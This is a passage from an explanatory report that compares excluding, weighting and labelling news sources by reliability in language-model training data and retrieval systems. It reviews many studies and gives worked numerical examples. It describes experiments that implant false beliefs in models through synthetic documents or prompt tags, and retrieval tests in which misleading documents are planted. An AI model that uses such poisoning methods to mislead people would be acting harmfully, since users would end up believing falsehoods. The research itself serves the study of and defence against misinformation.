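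The researchers found signs of the same influence in commercial models. When they gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state-coordinated news, the models completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, later reported that newer models complete such phrases considerably more often.

### Side effects of filtering

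Longpre and colleagues show that filtering training data can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. Removing text that a quality classifier scored poorly made the models better at most tasks, even though they had less data to learn from, but it also made them produce more toxic text (insulting, obscene or threatening). Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it but do worse on other tasks.

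One reason may be that quality and toxicity were not opposites in this data. The most toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than the least toxic ones, and books scored high on both. Reliability ratings could also have unexpected correlations, for instance with political leaning or subject. The researchers did not measure truthfulness, so their results can't show whether a reliability filter would work. They are still a good reason to test such a filter's effects on more than truthfulness before adopting it.

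Mohri and colleagues challenge filtering more broadly. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, often repeating the same text many times. They then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. Small models did best with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models.

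Developers still have reason to filter for now. The researchers estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat using RefinedWeb's filters only with about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs they cite. False news may also still do harm. A large model can learn to treat scrambled text as a separate kind of document, but the researchers expect that one trained on enough pages calling Copenhagen the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. They say false content that looks just like high-quality text could be harmful. Low-rated news may fit that description, since Gururangan and colleagues' filter could hardly tell it from high-rated news.

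A filter that removed more outlets on one side of politics could also affect how a model judges the other side. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They gave the models a political questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. Most of the changes were small. Training on news moved RoBERTa's scores by an average of 0.64 points on social questions and 0.90 on economic ones, while training on Reddit moved them by 1.60 and 0.61. Dropping partisan news outlets might therefore affect a model's economic views more than its social ones. Reddit had the larger effect on social views, and news raters mostly don't cover forums.

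The researchers also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The unmodified model was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 88.6% after extra training on left-leaning news and 86.5% after extra training on right-leaning news. Versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The reverse was true of versions trained on right-leaning text. Combining versions with different leanings raised accuracy to 90.9%.

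A threshold of 60 would remove most of the outlets that NewsGuard labels right-leaning, so a model trained on the rest might become slightly worse at detecting errors in left-leaning outlets. However, RoBERTa dates from 2019, and much larger models trained on the whole web may not be affected the same way.

### What a model would no longer learn

Exclusion would also remove true and useful text, and the loss would fall mainly on languages with little text online. Li and colleagues identified state media pages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, and used a database called State Media Monitor to separate outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters. Multiplying the two shares they report gives the share of text a developer would lose by excluding the controlled outlets.

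| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Pages lost by excluding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.2% |

Many of these outlets would presumably get low reliability ratings, as China Daily does, though government control doesn't guarantee one. A developer could drop them from the English data and lose almost nothing. In Uyghur, the same rule would remove a tenth of all pages, including whatever they contained about ordinary life, and the model might write the language less well. That is a reason to set the rule separately for each language, or to give such pages less weight instead of removing them.

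The table also depends on how the database classifies each outlet. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The change affected about nine million English pages in FineWeb. Under the previous year's classification, a developer excluding controlled outlets would have kept every page from American state media.

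Removing low-rated sources could also remove knowledge of the false claims themselves. A model can't easily correct a conspiracy theory that is missing from its training data, or recognise the phrases its believers use. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *When bad data leads to good models*, which argues that models exposed to toxic text in pretraining form a clearer internal representation of it, making toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. The same could be true of misinformation, though falsehood, unlike toxicity, often isn't visible in the wording of a text. Some knowledge of false claims would remain, because fact-checks on reliable sites also describe them. The loss would be greatest for claims that nobody had debunked.

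### Reliable publishers are already leaving

Many reliable websites are opting out of AI training data while developers decide whether to exclude unreliable ones. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors may copy its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

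Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to compile lists of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

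Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets blocked it most often (58.0%), followed by left-leaning (19.6%) and right-leaning outlets (4.1%).

Suppose a crawler used to collect 100 articles from high-rated outlets and 100 from low-rated ones. If blocking removed articles at the rates above, about 45 high-rated and 96 low-rated articles would remain, and the low-rated share would rise from 50% to 68%. Giving each low-rated article a weight of 0.46 would restore the original balance. Leaving the data unadjusted is therefore not neutral, because publishers' decisions to block crawlers have already tilted it towards low-rated outlets.

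Changes in FineWeb fit this account. As its share of text from highly factual outlets fell, the shares from hyperpartisan outlets grew by 29% on the right and 19% on the left. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump came after late 2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of their former number while those from controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute the fall to publishers opting out of crawling.

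Older crawls still contain much of what publishers now withhold. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024. The tilt should therefore be strongest for recent events, which a model can learn about only from recent pages.

Excluding low-rated outlets can correct the balance between good and bad sources, but it can't bring back the missing articles. In the example above, this would leave the developer with 45 articles instead of 200. The remaining articles might also lean left, because many neutral outlets would have blocked the crawler and the filter would have removed most right-leaning outlets.

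A developer can get some of the missing articles by paying for them. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Smaller developers and the makers of open datasets often can't afford such deals, so they are left with the most skewed data and have more to gain from weighting it by reliability.

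## Whether labelling sources in training works better than removing them

A developer can label an unreliable source's documents instead of removing them. The China Daily article about the railway line would stay in the training data, with "chinadaily.com.cn" written above it, and the model could still learn whatever is true in it.

### What a label can change

In the previous section's example, 30 pages repeat an invented vaccine story and 10 debunk it. Low-rated sites publish 25 of the pages that repeat it and none of the pages that debunk it. If we assume, as a simplification, that a model repeats a claim as often as its training pages do, a model trained without labels repeats this story 75% of the time.

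With labels, the model can learn a separate pattern for each group of sources. The low-rated pages always repeat the story, while only a third of the other 15 do. Its answer then depends on which kind of source it expects to follow the question:

chance of repeating = P(low-rated source | question) × 100% + P(other source | question) × 33%

If the question doesn't hint at a source, the model relies on the mix in its training data, where 25 of the 40 pages are low-rated, and the result is again 75%.

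| What the developer does | Chance that the model repeats the story |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Gives low-rated pages half the weight | 64% |
| Excludes low-rated pages | 33% |
| Labels every page but not the question | 75% |
| Labels every page and puts a high-rated label on the question | 33% |

In this simple model, labelling sources works as well as excluding unreliable ones only if something steers the language model towards better sources when it answers. That could be a label in the prompt, later training, or a preference for reliable sources that the language model has learned by itself.

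### Putting the address before each document

The best-known test of labels in pretraining is by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They trained the model to predict only the document's text, so it could use the domain as a clue but did not have to learn to produce it. The last 10% of training used documents without domains, because users' questions don't come with any. Without this last stage, a model trained with domains averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests that didn't include them, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen domains.

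The main results are for models with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, after selecting data with a quality classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With addresses | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The model with addresses matched the average score of one trained on 240 billion tokens while using 33% less data. The most relevant of the ten tests is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The model with addresses got about 27 more of these right than the standard model, but only about six more than the model trained on selected data. That six-question gap is less than one percentage point, and chance could easily move a score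 by one or two, so it doesn't show that labelling beats removal. The comparison is also limited because the classifier selected for general quality, and the dataset had already been filtered with it once.

Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they argue that repeat runs would vary little. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they did not study what happens after the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

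They also tested whether including a web address in the prompt changed the trained model's performance. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 without an address or worked examples. It scored 53.6 with boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with factmonster.com, a trivia site. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two addresses came from the improvement with the trivia site.

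The model may have responded more to the kind of site than to its reliability, since a trivia site is full of questions with correct answers. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved performance on common-knowledge tests. The training data contained no site with that address, so the model must have responded to the words in the name. Anyone, including a propagandist, can register a domain with "fact" in it.

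Replacing each domain with a meaningless string of characters, always the same one for the same site, left the average at 56.7. The benefit therefore comes from showing the model which documents belong together, and doesn't require a name with a reputation, let alone a reliability score. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well (56.6), although it's hard to judge a document's reliability from its topic.

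Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and rely on them more, or the grouping might just help it organise the text, without it learning which groups are better. The result for meaningless strings fits both explanations, because a model could still learn a site's record from the site's text. The result for topics fits the second better.

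### Which labels help, and when they fail

Nobody appears to have published a test of reliability ratings as pretraining labels. The nearest substitute is a score for educational value, which *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared with other labels. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their results on nine tests, with five worked examples before each question. Full web addresses raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8. The educational score, which had only three levels, gave an average of 46.6, and using both labels together gave 46.1. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method on their own data and found no improvement.

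The three levels may have been too coarse. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used two-digit scores from the same classifier, and the average rose to 47.3 over three training runs. This suggests that NewsGuard's score out of 100 would make a better label than its five bands. But combining the two-digit score with the address was no better in the end than using either alone, so a rating may add little for a model that is already given addresses.

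The follow-up also tried five extra tokens that were the same for every document and so carried no information. These raised the average to 47.1. The model processed them differently in good and bad documents, so it had evidently learned something about quality from the text itself. None of the nine tests covered misinformation, so these gains may not extend to it.

Labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages in which each sequence's label named the grammar rules that had produced it. They gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

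| Symbols given | Trained without labels | Trained with the most detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

The labelled model couldn't tell from five symbols which rules applied, presumably because the label had often given it the rules during training. Models trained with less detailed labels did slightly better than the unlabelled model on longer prompts. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a similar pattern in real text, where web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points with five worked examples but only 0.2 without any.

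People often ask short questions, such as "Do vaccines cause cancer?", that give a model few clues about whether to answer like a health agency or a conspiracy site. A model that relied on labels in training might be worse at using those clues. Chatbots usually receive long instructions before the user's question, which may help, but these experiments didn't test that.

Labels seem best suited to questions whose correct answer depends on the source's circumstances, such as its country. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news with information about its origin and found a modest but consistent benefit over giving that information only in the prompt. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, which identifies the outlet and often the country. A model can use the address to work out which country's president an article means. Whether a vaccine causes cancer doesn't vary by country,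 so for that question the model also has to learn which sources to trust.

In 2024, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed using labels for another purpose, to let a model cite the documents it learned from. Their method, source-aware training, adds document identifiers in a light stage of training after pretraining, according to Fan and colleagues in *Beyond URLs*. If it worked for a full web dataset, a developer could look up a source's current rating whenever the model cited it. But the model would still have learned any false claims in the data, and for a widely copied story, it might cite a reputable site that had only repeated it.

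### How a model might learn reliability by itself

Two hypotheses from 2023 suggest that a model could learn to favour reliable sources without anyone rating them.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model could learn to represent such sources as a group, called a truthful persona, and then answer as a member of that group would.

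Researchers gave Alpaca, an early chatbot, further training on true answers to TruthfulQA questions. On 164 unrelated questions from the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers cut the share to 10% or less. Since the test questions shared no facts with the training questions, the model must have learned a general way of answering. Part of what it learned could have been to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

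A second experiment tested sources directly, using invented sources that wrote equations with symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. The source's name came before each equation. The researchers then tested how the model predicted a source would use a symbol that had not appeared with that source's name in the data. The model predicted that a source that had been truthful about three symbols would be truthful about the fourth, but only if other sources in the data had been consistently truthful or untruthful. When each source was truthful about some symbols and not others, the model's predictions followed no clear pattern.

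Real sources are often reliable on some topics and unreliable on others. China Daily may be accurate about railways and misleading about politics, so a model that learned one level of trust for the whole site would make the same mistake as a source-level rating. An unreliable source can also imitate the style of a reliable one. Gururangan and colleagues showed this when their quality filter scored low-rated and high-rated news almost equally.

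*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a source's record can change how much a model learns from it later. The researchers trained a model on statements saying which famous people made-up names stood for, and on questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Statements with the first label always matched the answers, and statements with the second never did.

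The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with either label but without any questions. The model later answered questions about those names better if the statement had carried the reliable label. The effect was small, but larger in bigger models. On one test, however, the model learned more from statements with a label it had never seen than from those with the reliable label, and the researchers could not explain why.

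In another version of the experiment, the labels were right about a source's reliability 95% of the time, and the model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false statements more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. A model that learned to treat a good newspaper as reliable might likewise become more likely to absorb the newspaper's mistakes.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named news sources. Two sources gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots, and other training text agreed more often with one of them. When asked about chatbots that only the two sources had described, the model tended to follow the source with the better record.

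In both studies, "reliable" meant that a source agreed with the other training text. This works if most of that text is true. In the vaccine story, 30 pages repeat the claim and 10 debunk it, so a model that judged sources by agreement could trust the wrong ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

### Whether a model still believes text marked as false

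More recent tests are less encouraging for labels. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents that presented a false claim as true. They counted the model as believing the claim if it answered questions as though the claim were true.

In one test, they rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, which made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief somewhat. Wording may also have mattered more than the apparent source in an older study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), where false information misled models most when it was written like a research paper and least when it was written like a tweet.

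Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A longer warning that identified the false parts did no better on the plausible claims. When asked directly, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, but they learned the claims anyway.

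This suggests that warning labels may not neutralise low-rated news, since much of what such sites get wrong is plausible. The only method that fully prevented belief was training on conversations in which the model was told that the facts were false and instructed to pretend they were true, but a developer could hardly rewrite a whole web crawl that way.

The test was harsher than normal pretraining in some respects. The model read thousands of documents making the same false claim and no reliable documents contradicting it. It also had little chance to learn from experience what the warning meant, whereas a model that saw reliability labels throughout pretraining could learn that low-rated pages often conflict with others. Even so, the result shows that a model can understand a warning and still learn the false claim it warns about.

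Training can also make a model rely too heavily on a label. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about invented facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the falsehood as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The comparison with source labels is loose because the tag stated a fact rather than a rating, but the result shows that a model can learn to accept whatever appears in a certain place in the text, whether or not it is true.

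Later training can also make a model depend more on reliability labels without making it much better at fact-checking. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" labels on pieces of evidence without changing the evidence. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made the model 44% more likely to change its verdict after the swap in the main test, while its accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

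### Exclusion, weighting and labels compared

| Operation | What the model loses | What the developer can change after training | Whose judgement is built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | All text from sources below the threshold | Add the missing text through further training | The rater's, and the developer's choice of threshold |
| Weighting | Some of the influence of low-rated sources, including their accurate articles | Add more text from a source | The rater's, and the developer's choice of formula |
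| Address as label | No text | Change the address in the prompt | No rater's, but sources that agree with most of the training text may gain trust |
| Rating as label | No text | Change the rating in the prompt | The rater's, attached to every rated document |

Exclusion loses the most information, but it is the only one of the three that keeps a source's own pages out of the model. Wrongly excluding a source is easier to correct than wrongly including one. If a developer wrongly excluded a newspaper, further training on its articles could add much of what was missing. But once a model has been trained on a wrongly included site, changing the site's label won't remove the claims the model has already absorbed.

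Weighting does less damage when a site's score is slightly wrong, but it is less effective against a false story that is common on low-rated sites. In the vaccine example, halving the weight of those sites reduced the chance of repeating the story only from 75% to 64%.

Web addresses are the cheapest labels, because web crawls already record them and no one has to license a rating. A developer who trained a model with them could also put a trusted site's address before each question, and later switch to a different site without retraining. But the evidence that adding an address helps comes mainly from tests of trivia and everyday knowledge, and later training to turn the model into a chatbot might weaken the effect.

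Labelling sources would keep in the training data the right-leaning sites that a threshold of 60 mostly excludes, but it wouldn't eliminate political skew. If the developer steered every answer towards sites scoring above 60, the model would learn from right-leaning outlets but seldom answer as they do. Much of the skew would return, and outsiders would find it harder to notice than a list of excluded sites.

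A developer can both remove and label sources. The evidence supports removing the few sites that mostly publish false stories, because a model may learn plausible falsehoods even when they carry a warning label. For the much larger group of sites with middling ratings, keeping the text with its web address and adjusting its weight in training would lose less information than removing it, and a wrong rating would do less damage.

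## How retrieval systems can weigh sources, and what tests show

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, give an example of the conflicting evidence a model can get from a web search. Mehr, an Iranian news agency that Media Bias/Fact Check considers untrustworthy, reported that the French footballer Paul Pogba had quit his national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC contradicted the report.

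### Where a rating can act

A retrieval system handles such a question in four steps, and a rating can affect any of them.

1. *Finding pages.* The system searches an index for pages about the question. If the developer excludes Mehr here, the model never sees its report.
2. *Ranking.* The system cuts the pages into passages and keeps the few that match the question best. A developer can add credibility to this ranking.
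3. *Reading.* The model receives the passages, with or without a source label on each.
4. *Combining answers.* If the passages disagree, the model can weigh them itself. Alternatively, the system can get a separate answer from each source and hold a vote.

For the ranking step, Ge and colleagues use the formula

score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose Mehr's passage has a relevance of 0.80 and a credibility of 0.2, and the BBC's has 0.70 and 0.9. With β at 0.1, Mehr still ranks higher, by 0.82 to 0.79. With β at 0.2, the BBC wins by 0.88 to 0.84. The developer therefore has to choose β as well as a rater, and a high β could push a vague page from a good site above a precise answer from a mediocre one.

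### What models do when nobody rates the sources

Without ratings, the model has to choose between conflicting pages on its own. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, on disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two real web passages that supported opposite answers, and the researchers counted how often a model's answer matched each passage. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more objective left that rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. The researchers didn't tell the models where the passages came from, so these results reflect only the text.

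Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the reverse situation, in which the source is the only clue. They made pairs of fact tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. They then asked 13 open-weight models about that detail.

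All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. None of the agencies or newspapers existed, so the models must have responded to the kind of name.

These preferences reversed when the same social media user's table appeared twice: the models then favored it over the government agency. The repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no evidence. Naming two social media users above a single copy of the table shifted them by only six points, so the models were evidently responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

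Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they gave one small model extra training. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The test used multiple-choice questions with two equally plausible answers, so a model that already knows something about the subject may behave differently. Still, the same problem could arise in web search, where many sites copy the same article. Three copies of a propaganda story could outweigh one good report, even if the model would normally prefer the better source. Developers can reduce this risk by merging copied passages before the model reads them, while still counting outlets that confirmed a fact independently.

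### A vote weighted by reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG, a system that combines answers by a weighted vote. A language model answers the question using each source's documents separately. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and picks the answer with the highest total.

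In one of their examples, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* starts, and the correct answer is November 2017. Three of the six simulated sources have nothing relevant, which leaves three votes.

| Source | Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight (6 × reliability − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| B | November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
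| C | November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

A simple majority would choose 2018. In the weighted vote, 2018 gets 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and loses to 2017, which gets 4.34.

The 6 in the formula is the number of sources, and it widens the gap between more and less reliable ones. If the system had used the reliabilities themselves as weights, 2017 would still have won, by 0.89 to 0.58. But if one of the sources that gave no answer, with a reliability of 0.32, had also answered 2018, that wrong answer would have won by 0.90 to 0.89. With the formula, it would still have lost, by 2.40 to 4.34.

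RA-RAG doesn't need a human rater because it estimates reliability from agreement:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Put a set of factual questions to all the sources, and treat the winner of each vote as the correct answer.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that matched the winners, ignoring questions it couldn't answer.
4. Recalculate the weights and repeat until they settle.

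Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, apply a similar idea to single documents, trusting those that fit best with the others.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three collections of factual questions, using 200 questions from each to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. They simulated the sources by mixing true and false documents in set proportions. RA-RAG beat ordinary retrieval, an unweighted vote and a published defence against misinformation, and came close to a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. In the hardest test, up to seven of nine sources were accurate only 10% of the time. The unweighted vote did much worse once more than four sources were this inaccurate, while RA-RAG held up well.

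To save time, RA-RAG uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for consulting all of them, and used less than 1% of the computation. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking relevance reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

Estimating reliability from agreement can fail badly when unreliable sources copy one another. Suppose three sites in a network publish the same false stories, and two independent sites report the same events accurately. The network wins every vote by three to two, so each of its sites gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, while each accurate site gets 0 and −1. Further rounds don't correct the mistake. An outside rating could prevent it because it doesn't depend on the vote.

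The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources: two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. RA-RAG's method put them at 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, while human fact-checks gave 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. The estimates are close, but searches about a famous politician's disputed claim may well return the fact-checks themselves. Hwang and colleagues concede that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there is less to compare. In this experiment they tested only the estimates, not whether using them improved a model's answers.

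### Training a model to use credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models of the time made limited use of credibility labels in a prompt. To teach models to use the labels, they marked passages as high, medium or low credibility and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the known correct answer. They then trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 15,000 examples.

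The training labels reflected only how well a passage matched the question. For their tests, the researchers also took account of its age and source:

credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced if the page is out of date) and (source reliability)

The test closest to unreliable news used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Language models wrote fake articles supporting wrong options. The table shows the share of correct answers when three quarters of the articles were fake.

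| Model | No labels | Low-credibility articles discarded | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 29.1% | 40.8% | not trained |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Training helped, but it may no longer be necessary, because ChatGPT reached 45.0% without it when the researchers told the model to reason about each document's credibility before answering. That was slightly higher than the trained Llama model's score.

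Discarding did worse than labelling even though it removed every fake, possibly because the formula also gives a low score to real articles that the search software considers poor matches. The system may therefore have discarded some of the articles that contained the answer. On another set of questions, where the problem was outdated news, discarding beat labels in the prompt for all seven models without the special training. Pan and colleagues prefer labels because discarding can lose useful information, but each method did better under different conditions in their tests.

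### Reliability-guided reasoning

Some questions require a model to combine facts from several pages, and one false fact can make the answer wrong. One such question is which cartoon character created in 1934 the University of Oregon may use under a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. One page describes the deal, another gives the year Donald Duck was created, and a planted false page claims the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

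Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, break pages into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". Another model, the evaluator, gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the statements by

reliability = 0.4 × relevance to the question + 0.6 × credibility

If relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1, a false statement with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1 scores 0.42, while a true one with a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 1 scores 0.84. A language model picks from the top-ranked statements to start several chains of facts, then extends the most promising chains step by step. After each step, the system adds the chain to the question and ranks the statements again. The final model answers from either the statements in the best chains or the original documents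 they came from.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions each from the HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue collections. They added one misleading AI-written document to the pages for each question. With that document added, Llama 3 8B using ordinary retrieval gave exactly correct answers to 19.3% of the HotpotQA questions, down from 49.9%.

They then compared defences in two settings. In what they call the ideal setting, every Wikipedia document gets a credibility score of 10 and every invented document gets a 1. In the other, the evaluator has to assign the scores. These are the results for the same model on HotpotQA:

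| Defence | Ideal scores | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from statements | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

### Ratings that are correct by construction

The researchers had the false document written, so they know to give it a low ideal score. With these ideal scores, even the simplest defence recovers almost all the lost accuracy, raising it from 19.3% to 48.4%. This shows that a model can use correct ratings, but it does not show whether anyone can supply them.

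When the evaluator assigned the scores, simple labels lost about 10 points and the two versions of ReliableRAG lost 13 and 23. The better version's lead over simple labels shrank from 5.0 points to 1.8, and the other version fell behind simple labels. Excluding low-scoring documents gave 38.6%, about the same as showing the scores. On the other two collections, the version that answers from statements stayed 4 to 7 points ahead of simple labels.

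Some of that lead probably comes from combining true facts better, rather than from rejecting false ones. With ideal scores, ReliableRAG got 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA despite the false document, while ordinary retrieval got 23.5% without one.

The evaluator's scores are more realistic than the ideal ones, but they aren't source ratings either. The evaluator uses what it learned in training to judge whether a statement is true, without considering who published it. It would probably do worst on recent news, which its training data doesn't cover. In these tests the evaluator was GLM-4-Flash, which also wrote the false documents. It separated real from false documents fairly well, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.67 on single statements, partly because misleading documents also contain true statements.

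Pan and colleagues' fake news test has the same flaw as the ideal setting, since they rated every invented article low and every article from a reputable news site high. In another experiment, they labelled passages "high" if they contained the evidence for the right answer and "low" if they didn't. This improved their smaller model's accuracy by an average of 14 points on three collections, but the model could use the labels to find the evidence. Hwang and colleagues' simulated sources are more realistic in one way, because even the reliable ones are sometimes wrong.

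Real ratings contain errors that none of these tests include. In Park and colleagues' sample of political articles, outlets' labels matched the coders' verdicts only 51% of the time. A model that has learned to follow labels could do worse with such ratings than a model without any, because it would reject accurate articles from low-rated sites and accept false ones from high-rated sites.

### A test with real ratings and real pages

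Ge and colleagues come closest to a realistic test. They took claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top 10 Google results. They kept 611 questions for which GPT-4 found at least one page supporting each answer. The source ratings and descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

The table shows the share of correct answers when the model answered directly from the five best passages.

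| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Exclude low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe each source to the model | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

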